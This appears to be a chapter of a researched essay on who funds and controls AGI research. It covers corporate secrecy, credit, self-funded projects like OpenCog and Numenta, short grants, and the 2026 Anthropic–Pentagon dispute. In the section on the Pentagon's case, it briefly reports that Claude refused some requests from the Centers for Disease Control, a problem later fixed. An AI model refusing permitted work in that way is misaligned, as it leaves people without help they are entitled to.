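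Secrecy can make AI safer by keeping a dangerous tool from people who would misuse it and by not helping less careful rivals catch up. A company worried about misuse would probably withhold the tool and instructions for doing harm, but publish what it knows about the dangers. If it were protecting its profits instead, it would probably withhold whatever would help a competitor or put off a customer, and stop caring about secrecy once the information had no commercial value. The table compares these expectations with what the companies did.

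| Case | Withheld | Made public | Motive that fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Full weights, for nearly nine months | Method, smaller models | Preventing misuse |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Weights | Size, design, sources of data | Either |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Size, design, data, method | Test results, known risks | Commercial |
| Google's papers, from 2023 | Findings not yet used in products | Older findings | Commercial |
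| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Safety report, for three weeks | The model, benchmark scores | Commercial |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | The model, from most customers | Its hacking ability | Preventing misuse |

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the hardest case to defend on safety grounds, because nobody could have misused the information Google left out, and users needed it. Google had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Google released the model in March 2025 without the document that explains how developers built and tested it, and published a simplified six-page version three weeks later.

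DeepMind's embargo also looks commercial, since a lead over competitors may be gone in six months while most dangers would remain. Papers on weaknesses in OpenAI's models are an exception. A short delay, though not an indefinite one, would have been reasonable for them, because security researchers often delay reports of a flaw until the maker has had time to fix it.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview fits the safety explanation much better. In April 2026 the company gave up general sales of the model by restricting it to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was much better than its predecessors at exploiting software flaws. Two months later Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards.

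The argument about less careful rivals is much harder to test, because it would justify withholding anything a competitor could use, and a company that cared only about profit would withhold the same things. Whether the company gives something up to slow the race is better evidence. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it, but during those months it also released ChatGPT, which did more than any paper to make its rivals hurry.

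### Who gets the credit

The paper on AlphaGo had 20 authors, and a reader could guess what the first few had done. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000. OpenAI signed the GPT-4 report as an organisation and used several pages at the end to list who had worked on what. These long lists are probably fairer than short ones, because training such a model takes hundreds of people. But an employer who finds an applicant's name among 3,000 others learns little except where the applicant worked.

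Researchers whose work is never published have to rely on what colleagues know about them. This may do little harm at the top of the field, where people often move between laboratories and rivals know whom to approach. It does more harm to researchers who want to move to a university, because hiring committees have no papers to read. Houssard quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who argued in 2024 that research counts as science only if it is published in enough detail for others to reproduce it. By that standard, much of the work on today's best models is engineering, even when it is original.

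Published work can be worth a great deal to its authors because investors can look it up. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years to start a company that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Someone who made an equally important but unpublished improvement to Gemini might struggle to prove it to investors.

Credit can be shared unevenly even when the work is public, as the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry shows. Half went to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new proteins, and Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, shared the other half. The AlphaFold2 paper marks 19 of its authors as equal contributors, but the Nobel rules allow at most three people to share a prize. Chesterman and Loy describe the award as quietly disorienting for universities, because a company had conceived and paid for the research.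 But the company also relied on outside work, since AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists, mostly in universities and public institutes, had worked out in the laboratory.

Google kept the software but lost many of the people whose reputations rested on it. By August 2026, 13 of the 29 authors in Zeki's count had left DeepMind. Jumper went to Anthropic in June, and two of his co-authors, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed.

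### Leaving in order to speak

Geoffrey Hinton, who had left the United States in 1987 partly to avoid military money, joined Google in 2013 when it bought his small company. He resigned in May 2023, at 75, and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this would affect Google. He also said that Google had acted very responsibly. He felt he could not speak freely about the industry while one of its largest companies was paying him, although as far as anyone knows, Google had not told him to keep quiet.

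Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, gave a similar reason when he left in October 2024. He said the company's rules on what staff could publish had become too restrictive for him, though he had helped write them and thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits.

Researchers who left a company were not always free to criticise it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it, and had threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the requirement and let him keep the shares. His refusal is unusually good evidence of what a researcher values, because he believed he was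 giving up a known sum only for the freedom to speak. Hinton was near the end of his career and already wealthy, so he gave up much less.

### Openness at the end of 2026

The leading companies still publish a good deal of research, especially on safety, and long reports on how they test their models, but they rarely publish how they train them. OpenAI released the weights of two smaller models in August 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2, but not those of its flagship models. Most of the best models with open weights are Chinese. Nolan reported in August 2026 that some of these models were ahead of Google's, which makes it harder to argue that a company has to keep its weights secret to stay competitive.

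Outsiders cannot use some of the most capable systems in any form. An internal OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry in May 2026, and in November Anthropic published four papers on cryptography based on the work of an internal version of Claude. Mathematicians can check these proofs without knowing anything about the models that found them, but they cannot run the models on other problems or study their failures.

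Proposals for outside review may miss models that companies never release. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* discusses Hassabis's 2026 proposal that companies voluntarily show a new model to a standards body up to 30 days before release. One critic asked whether the plan would cover a model that a company used only to develop more powerful AI.

The companies have recently chosen to publish one kind of figure they could have kept secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI gave its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the *i*th piece of a text with *N* pieces, the loss is

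*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

and the perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. A better model might give it one in two, for a perplexity of 2.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, used OpenAI's figures to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Without these figures, outsiders could not have measured the acceleration. But OpenAI tested its models on its private code, so nobody else can repeat the measurement. The GPT-4 report included a similar graph, also based on OpenAI's own code, which showed compute only as a fraction of what GPT-4 used.

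Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman then proposed that laboratories agree on limits to AI's abilities, possibly measured by perplexity. In December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. He also argued that the measure was easy to game and missed much of what makes a model capable. Two companies' perplexities are comparable only if both use the same text and divide it into pieces in the same way, so a real agreement would require them to share more than they have so far.

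### Who else could pay

Companies defend these arrangements by saying that nobody else can pay for the work. Hassabis told Fortune that DeepMind needed commercial success to keep giving away things like AlphaFold.

The argument that only companies can afford AGI research was weak when DeepMind was doing its best-known science, because a group of countries could have afforded a public equivalent. DeepMind spent £200 million on staff in 2017, while the European governments that fund the physics laboratory CERN together pay more than a billion Swiss francs a year. But governments might not have kept funding the work through early failures, such as when DeepMind's program could not score at Pong.

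The argument is much stronger today. Google is on track to spend $190 billion in 2026, largely because of AI, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Much of that pays for services to customers, but the total is more than half the cost of the Apollo programme in today's money. A large government could spend that much, but none has offered to do so for open AI research. OpenAI could not raise even 1% of that amount as a non-profit.

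High costs also explain some of the secrecy. Investors expect to recover the billions they put in, and rivals could copy a published method for much less than it cost to develop. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, so it can hardly afford to give its research away. Google's other businesses pay for its research, so it could afford to be more open, but it tightened its publication rules too. The need to recover costs also does not explain why a company would delay a safety report or hold back a paper that made its model look bad.

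Researchers who join a rich company for its compute aren't guaranteed to get enough of it. DeepMind's researchers have complained that they can't get enough of Google's chips while Google sells them to Anthropic and other competitors, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*. Google has to decide whether it will earn more by selling a chip or by using it for its own research, and the researchers have little say in that decision.

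## Self-funded and volunteer AGI projects

AGI research needed far less money in the 2000s than it does now, but hardly anyone would fund it. People who wanted to build AGI often paid for the work themselves, using savings or profits from other software, or did it in their spare time.

### Before AGI was respectable

Ben Goertzel, one of the three researchers behind the AGI-09 survey, had wanted to build a thinking machine since he was a teenager. Computer science departments in the 1980s mostly studied narrower problems, so he took a PhD in mathematics and developed his own ideas on the side. He told Muehlhauser, in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the first AGI workshop, in 2006, showed him how many AI researchers had the same ambition. Some already had projects under way but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations, which would have made it hard to apply for grants.

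The workshop was itself self-funded. Goertzel had asked Bruce Klein, a futurist interested in extending human life, to help him raise money for AGI research. Klein approached investors for a while without success, then decided to make the subject more respectable before asking again. The two men made the workshop free so that the right people would come, and paid for it from their own limited funds.

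By 2010 Goertzel had talked to a number of people rich enough to pay for his whole project. Many liked it but needed a reason to believe it would work. Goertzel complained that if they asked an AI expert at the local university, they would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away. If they read Ray Kurzweil, a famously optimistic futurist, they would find a date of 2029 and start worrying about it around 2025. Goertzel was joking about 2025, but investors did start putting money into AGI at about that time.

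Members of the AGI mailing list discussed the same difficulty in 2007. One pointed out that venture capitalists manage other people's money and have to answer for it, while wealthy individuals can accept terrible odds. He also suggested that researchers could manage without either, because anyone clever enough to build AGI could first solve a more saleable computing problem and use the proceeds to fund AGI.

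Unfashionable ideas can also be bad. Even readers who thought AGI was possible told Goertzel that his design had too many parts that could go wrong, and that would have been a reasonable ground for a funder to reject it.

### Novamente and its customers

Goertzel had plenty of money during the dot-com boom, when his first AI company, Webmind, employed more than 120 people, 45 of them on AGI research. Webmind closed in April 2001. *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001) describes the "torture" of taking a technology company bankrupt. Goertzel then continued the research at a much smaller firm, Novamente.

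Novamente supported itself mainly by building narrow AI software for customers. It worked on programs that answered questions in ordinary language, and a sister company, Biomind, licensed software for analysing biological data. According to Nason (2007), in *Ben Goertzel*, Biomind's customers included the US Centers for Disease Control and one of the National Institutes of Health. By paying for this software, public agencies indirectly helped support an AGI project.

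Funding research from contract profits is slow. If a small firm makes a 20% profit on its contracts, it has to sell $500,000 of work to pay one researcher $100,000. The programmers who understand the AGI design are also the ones who serve customers, and most of them will be busy with that work at any given time.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, Goertzel (2004) called progress funded by consulting revenue "*massively* too sluggish". That December, his non-profit was trying to raise $80,000 for pure AGI research and wanted programmers, paid or unpaid. It planned to use the money to build a version of Novamente that, by the end of 2005, could control a body in a simulated world and talk to others there. At the $130,000 a year he later budgeted per employee, $80,000 would have paid one person for about seven months.

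Customers also affected what Novamente built. By October 2010 Goertzel estimated that he and his colleagues had implemented about 40% of the design, though he added that 40% of a brain does not give 40% of a brain's abilities. They had chosen which parts to implement largely because those parts were useful for application projects, and he would have picked different ones as a basis for AGI.

Novamente's customers steered its work without having to care about AGI or know that it was the firm's real aim. Goertzel had no reason to invent this influence, since it made his years of work look less useful. Novamente could refuse any one contract but not all of them, so a professor with a basic research grant might well have had more say over what to build next.

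Goertzel instead wanted a team of 33 people, including ten AI programmers, five more to make the software run well on many machines, and small teams for robots and virtual worlds. With hardware and an office, this would cost $5 million a year, or $25 million for five years, and perhaps $10 million if most of the staff worked in cheaper countries. He bet that the result would be an "AGI toddler", with roughly the understanding of a small child. Two years earlier, Goertzel (2008) had told the AGI list that a couple of dozen people could build AGI in five to ten years.

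These forecasts all assumed proper funding, so nobody could show they were wrong while he lacked it. They came closest to being tested in December 2017, when his new company, SingularityNET, raised $36 million in about a minute by selling a cryptocurrency. That was more than he had asked for in 2010, but the company's main purpose was to build a marketplace where AI programs could buy and sell services, so only part of the money went to AGI. In 2024, his group released an early version of OpenCog Hyperon, a rewrite of his earlier system. Hyperon has not produced the toddler-level AI, which counts somewhat against the 2010 estimate, although he never got to run the project he had described.

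### Opening the code

In 2008 Goertzel and his colleagues turned part of Novamente's software into OpenCog, an open-source project. Goertzel has said that a main reason for building an AGI community was to attract money or volunteers to his own work, and open code was an obvious way to get volunteers.

OpenCog still needed some paid staff. OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project* records that the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, paid for one full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and one part-time developer, Joel Pitt, from January 2008. Novamente also contributed staff. That summer, Google's programme for open-source projects paid eleven students $4,500 each, about $50,000 in total, to work on OpenCog, though someone had to teach them the system first.

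The Singularity Institute was a surprising backer because its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had argued in 2001 that general AI was the wrong kind of project for open source (message quoted by Reason, 2001, in *question for the singularity institute people*). Open-source programmers work best on tools with clear boundaries, which can be improved one piece at a time. Yudkowsky (2001) allowed that a part-time volunteer might take on a clearly separate piece of an AGI, but as a member of a closed project.

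Others thought openness would make AGI safer. Hibbard argued in *Open Source AI*, presented at the 2008 AGI conference, that openness would discourage corruption, let many people look for errors and encourage political cooperation. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubted that anyone could guarantee a friendly AGI but thought developers could improve the odds.

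Volunteers could also lend computers. In late 2007 members of the AGI list discussed a network of home machines that would each run part of an AGI. Even a supporter of the idea thought such a network would be too slow for the hardest problems, because the AGI's parts would need to exchange far more data than home internet connections could carry.

Goertzel (2010) wrote that the Singularity Institute's relationship with OpenCog "diminished substantially" after the institute changed leaders, though he thought its early help had been essential.

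### Who owned OpenCog

A company that can't pay programmers can offer them shares, which members of the AGI list also debated. Shares are worth a fortune if the company builds AGI and nothing if it fails, and Webmind had shown that failure was more likely. Shares also give the company a reason to keep its code secret, since a rival with the code could build the same product. An open licence offers contributors no payment, but it lets them take the code with them if they fall out with the project.

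OpenCog's organisers wanted both shared code and the option of selling commercial licences. In *OpenCog repositories* (April 2008), Hart favoured the Affero GPL, which lets anyone use and change a program but requires them to share their changes, even if they only run it as an online service. He also proposed that contributors grant copyright to the Singularity Institute while keeping their own. The institute could then sell companies, including Novamente, the right to use OpenCog in closed-source products.

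If a volunteer spent a year on a better learning algorithm for OpenCog, Hart's proposal would let a company with a special licence build on it without sharing its improvements, while everyone else would have to share theirs. The volunteer might reasonably ask why. Hart would presumably have answered that the licences could bring in money for the project, and that someone had to be able to change the terms later without tracking down every contributor.

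A month later the developers were adding copyright notices to the files. In *preparing to move opencog to public VCS* (2008), an exchange on the same mailing list, Hart explained that recent original work by Pitt, Gama and a third developer, which the institute had funded, should carry the institute's name, and everything else should carry Novamente's. He suggested also naming the programmers who wrote each file. So the copyright went to the organizations that paid for the work, much as it does in a company, even though the project gave its code away.

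There was also a disagreement over credit. That October someone remarked that Linas Vepstas, who worked on language, was the only person doing serious work on OpenCog. Goertzel called this "silly, and completely false" and listed what the others had done. Trent Waddington (2008), in *staging and main*, admitted making the remark and said he had meant that Vepstas was writing new code while the rest were moving existing code from Novamente, some of it from software for virtual pets. Moving old code is necessary and thankless, and this code existed because customers had once wanted it.

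The developers were arguing partly on a closed list. When Hart asked people to send further replies there, Vepstas (2008) objected that an open-source project should hold its discussions in public. Another developer, in *staging and main* (2008), confirmed that outsiders could not simply join the list and said this had made him uneasy.

Some would-be volunteers felt shut out. Louie, in *Has anyone here ever tried to contribute to the OpenCog project?*, wrote that he had downloaded the code in late 2009 and found that large parts were missing, because Novamente was withholding them until someone paid. OpenCog's developers denied this, saying that the core had always worked by itself and that they had released all the major features by the end of 2009. But they also said that they had built some interesting features so badly during "rushed commercial contracts" that it was easier to rewrite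 them. Louie conceded that his information was a year and a half old. The code was probably usable for people who knew it, but a stranger could easily conclude otherwise.

A former contributor, quantumg (2010), was harsher in *Artificial General Intelligence*. He blamed his 2008 departure on poor engineering and leadership, along with some personality clashes, though he still thought Goertzel's theory was sound. Volunteers can leave whenever they like, and a project that can't pay them has little besides good management to keep them.

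### Three founders with money

Jeff Hawkins, Marek Rosa and John Carmack each made money from popular products and then turned to AGI, as the mailing list member had recommended. The table compares their projects.

| | Numenta and Thousand Brains | GoodAI | Keen Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Hawkins, handheld computers | Rosa, video games | Carmack, video games and virtual reality |
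| Money | Mostly private, total undisclosed | $10 million from Rosa at the start | $20 million from investors, after Carmack's own funds |
| Published | Neuroscience papers, books, code | Papers, software, a test of long-term memory | Talks, code for a robot that plays Atari |
| Results | Software that spots odd patterns in data, a system that recognises objects | Assistants and game characters that remember | A robot that learns games on a real console |
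| Later outside money | Gates Foundation, at least $2.69 million | No large investor known | None of similar size announced |

Hawkins had tried academia first. In *On Intelligence* (2004), he recalls that MIT rejected him when he proposed to build intelligent machines by studying the brain. Berkeley later admitted him as a graduate student but turned down his plan for a theory of the neocortex, the brain's wrinkled outer layer, because nobody there was working on one. He went back to industry, invented the PalmPilot, and used his wealth to open a neuroscience institute in 2002. In 2005 he founded Numenta with his business partner Donna Dubinsky and the engineer Dileep George.

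His theory is that the neocortex consists of thousands of similar columns. Each column learns its own models of objects by combining what it senses with where the sensor is, and the columns then vote on which object is being seen or touched. Numenta worked on versions of this idea for nearly 20 years, with some detours. In the early 2020s, it used what it had learned about sparse activity, in which only a few brain cells fire at once, to make conventional neural networks run faster for customers.

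The Thousand Brains Project, which started inside Numenta in 2024 and became a separate non-profit the next year, returned to the original aim. Its system, Monty, learns an object by moving a small sensor over it, and needs far less data and compute than most deep learning. The Gates Foundation's interest is probably explained partly by its focus on health and poverty in poor countries, where AI that runs on cheap equipment would be useful.

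The project is unusually open. Viviane Clay, who leads it, explains in *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing* that anyone can use the code, the team publishes its research meetings, and Numenta has promised not to enforce its patents on the work. Numenta plans to keep patenting new findings so that nobody else can use patents to close the technology off. Clay thinks a powerful technology would not stay with one well-meaning owner anyway. A forum member replied that openness would mostly benefit people who already owned factories and could build robots. Clay accepted that many uses would need hardware most people can't get, but said Monty was nowhere near able to replace anyone's job.

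Rosa founded GoodAI in Prague in 2014 with $10 million he had earned from the game Space Engineers. He wanted a system that would learn skills gradually, so that each skill made the next easier to learn. For a later design, Badger, his team studied networks of many small, identical agents that would learn by communicating with one another. In the mid-2010s most AI money went to networks that learned one task very well, and a project with no product or deadline had little to offer an ordinary investor.

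Goertzel noted that GoodAI was interested in releasing much of its code, and it did release some. Rosa also became a sponsor, announcing a $5 million prize fund for outside researchers in 2017, and GoodAI later gave grants for work related to Badger. Neither produced a general learner. After large language models became popular, GoodAI built memory systems on top of other companies' models, and also worked on game characters and autonomous drones. Nobody could have forced Rosa to make this change, so it is good evidence that researchers choose their work based on results as well as money.

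Carmack, who co-wrote the game Doom, gave up his full-time job in Facebook's virtual reality business in 2019 to work on AGI at home. He thought the essential program might take only tens of thousands of lines of code, few enough for one person to write. In 2022 he raised $20 million for Keen Technologies (unrelated to Rosa's games company, Keen Software House). He said he could have put up the money himself, but that risking other people's money would make him more disciplined.

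The next year Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, joined him after DeepMind closed the Edmonton office where Sutton worked. They want an AI that keeps learning from a single stream of experience, as an animal does, instead of learning once from a huge collection of text. To study this, Keen built a robot that watches a real Atari console through a camera and moves the joystick. Most Atari research uses a simulated game that pauses until the program chooses a move, but a real console keeps running, so a slow learner loses. DeepMind had taught programs to play these games a decade earlier, which suggests how far Keen's problem is from the systems that companies now sell.

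By late 2026, none of the three had a system that could compete with the leading companies' models. Their ideas could still matter, since Hawkins and Sutton are trying to fix weaknesses in those models, particularly their need for huge amounts of data. George, who left Numenta to found another AI company, now has a much larger budget. Goertzel writes in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that George leads an AGI programme at the Astera Institute backed by more than $1 billion. Jed McCaleb, who made a fortune in cryptocurrency, funds the institute.

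The founders' choices are also better evidence of what they wanted than Goertzel's are. He spent years asking for outside money and paid his own way mostly because he couldn't get it. He still tells people who ask him for funds that he is "continually struggling" to find money himself. Hawkins, Rosa and Carmack could have taken well-paid jobs or retired. They evidently valued choosing their own problem very highly, though it cost them a much smaller share of their wealth than it would cost most researchers.

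### Freedom to be wrong

If a good idea needs 20 years to work, a rich and stubborn owner may be the only sponsor who will wait for it. Hawkins has worked on one theory for more than 20 years, and in 2010 Goertzel was still refining a design he had begun around 1996. DeepMind moved most of the AlphaFold2 team to other projects within a year.

A self-funded project can sustain a bad idea as long as a good one. In 2010 Goertzel wrote that he had examined himself for wishful thinking and concluded that his design made sense. He may have been sincere, but people are poor judges of their own wishful thinking, and most potential funders would not read a 900-page book on the design. Other researchers have reviewers and rival laboratories to check their thinking, though sometimes unfairly.

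Numenta submitted its brain theories to journals, but outsiders had more trouble judging its software because one of the main tests was Numenta's own benchmark for spotting unusual events in data. Numenta's method did very well on it. Two computer scientists, Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh, later found serious flaws in several popular benchmarks of this kind, including Numenta's. Researchers at large companies also write tests that suit their systems, but more people check the tests.

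Carmack's investors give him a reason to work hard, but they can't tell him whether his theory of learning is right. Sutton can judge it better, although he joined because he already agreed with much of it.

Open code helps only if other people run it. OpenCog's code was open from 2008, but anyone who could not compile it could not use it to test whether the theory worked.

A small budget also affects which ideas researchers pursue. Someone with a few million dollars can test whether intelligence needs a clever design and little data, but not whether it needs a $1 billion training run. Most self-funded projects chose clever design over scale. Their founders may all have believed in that approach, but anyone who believed in scale would have joined a company or started one with outside money, as OpenAI's founders did when donations to their non-profit fell short.

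### Living on small grants

Some researchers are neither rich nor employed, and live on grants that cover little more than rent and food. OpenCog had people in this position. One of its developers told Louie that a team in Hong Kong had a grant to work on OpenCog full time for two years, while most of the others could contribute only through loosely related contracts. The grant was small by company standards, but it paid for full-time work on OpenCog, which Novamente's customers would not fund.

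Many independent researchers now work on alignment. The Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes private donations, has funded many of them, often for six months or a year at a time. They don't answer to an employer, but they also have no colleagues nearby, no students and little compute.

Short grants limit researchers' freedom. If a researcher has a six-month grant and needs a month to write up results and apply for the next one, she spends a sixth of her time staying funded. She also has good reason to choose a problem that will produce results within five months, so a funder can influence what she works on without specifying a topic.

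There are also few funders, and they tend to know one another. If one finds a proposal implausible, the others may too, so the selection effect could be as strong as it was at ARPA in the 1960s. The money can disappear too. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started making grants in early 2022 and became a major source of money for this kind of work. The exchange collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of its promises, and some researchers who had already left jobs had to look for new ones.

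### What it costs now

A self-funded researcher used to need only a salary and a good computer. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000 a year, excluding salary.

At that rate, the 15 programmers at the centre of Goertzel's 2010 plan would use $9 million worth of AI a year, nearly twice the budget for his whole team of 33. If six people at Keen used AI at the same rate and were each paid $200,000 a year, they would use up Carmack's $20 million in a little over four years.

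A researcher with savings of *S* and living costs of *L* a year, who spends *d* dollars on AI each working day, can last *S* / (*L* + 250*d*) years, assuming 250 working days a year. With $200,000 saved and living costs of $40,000 a year, a researcher who uses $20 of AI a day can last almost four and a half years. One who uses as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher would run out of money in less than four months.

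The $600,000 figure measures what people use when their employer pays, so nobody has to spend that much. List prices are also higher than OpenAI's own costs, and a researcher who runs an open-weight model on her own machine can pay much less. But the figure excludes the compute for training new models, which many AGI ideas would need.

AI agents now do some of the work Goertzel wanted to hire people for. In 2010 he thought he needed five programmers just to make OpenCog run efficiently on many machines, and one person with good agents could now do much of that. This should help self-funded researchers most with their oldest problem, finding enough skilled people who would work for little or nothing. But companies usually get the same agents earlier and can run thousands at once.

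## How staff responded to military contracts at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Few people can now pay for their own AGI research, so most researchers have an employer, which may take on a military customer years after they join. Google has done this twice. It backed out in 2018 after thousands of staff objected, but went ahead in 2026 despite objections from a smaller number.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage, because it had far more footage than its analysts could watch. Google supplied software and engineers. The first contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, very little for Google. The company said its software was for non-offensive uses, but *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the analysis as part of the military's targeting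 work.

In spring 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned, according to press reports at the time. Nine engineers also refused to build a security feature that Google needed for classified work. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, so the Pentagon still got its system (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

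Google then published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that broke international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces on other things. Later that year it dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who had made Google promise in 2014 to keep DeepMind's technology out of military hands, co-wrote the announcement. He told an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments. He also said the principles had not changed, which is hard to accept because Google had deleted its list of things it would not build.

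### Anthropic keeps two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the best record of how the 2026 dispute began. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. It allowed the military to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

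That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued by email that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the words "any lawful use".

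Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

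Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on unrelated work. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close".

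### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument was that the government should decide how the military uses AI. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a post by Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, which said that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". This is a serious democratic argument, because Congress can change the laws on surveillance and war and voters can remove a president, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier set its own limits, officers would also have to remember which model they could use for which task.

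According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that worked without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military little in practice, and the Pentagon was defending the principle that a supplier should not set them.

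A promise to obey the law rules out less than Parnell's statement suggests. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and have AI combine it into detailed pictures of people's lives, which amounts to mass surveillance. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban the weapons, and the department can rewrite the directive.

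The Pentagon also worried that Claude would fail at a critical moment. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit, which a commander under missile attack would have no time to do. The Pentagon also pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned its use in a military operation. Lin gave these incidents little weight. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

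In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer, writing for a think tank close to the administration, argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do, but a much weaker reason to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic.

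### The companies that accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. It had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits and claimed that its contract protected them, though some analysts found large loopholes. Amodei told his staff that the protections were "safety theater". After employees protested and customers boycotted ChatGPT, Sam Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Elon Musk's xAI also accepted "all lawful use".

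Google followed in late April, letting the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The contract says that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI policy, said Google would also have to remove any safeguards in the models that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract gave at least some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, though outsiders had seen only part of it.

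On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia were among them.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had used two laws against it. In August Lin ruled in its favour on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could reach Claude through a back door once the military had installed it, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings are hard to inspect.

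In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without malice, but held that this law did not require malice. The majority said the risk depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice.

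The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed three major rulings in the government's favor since 2018.

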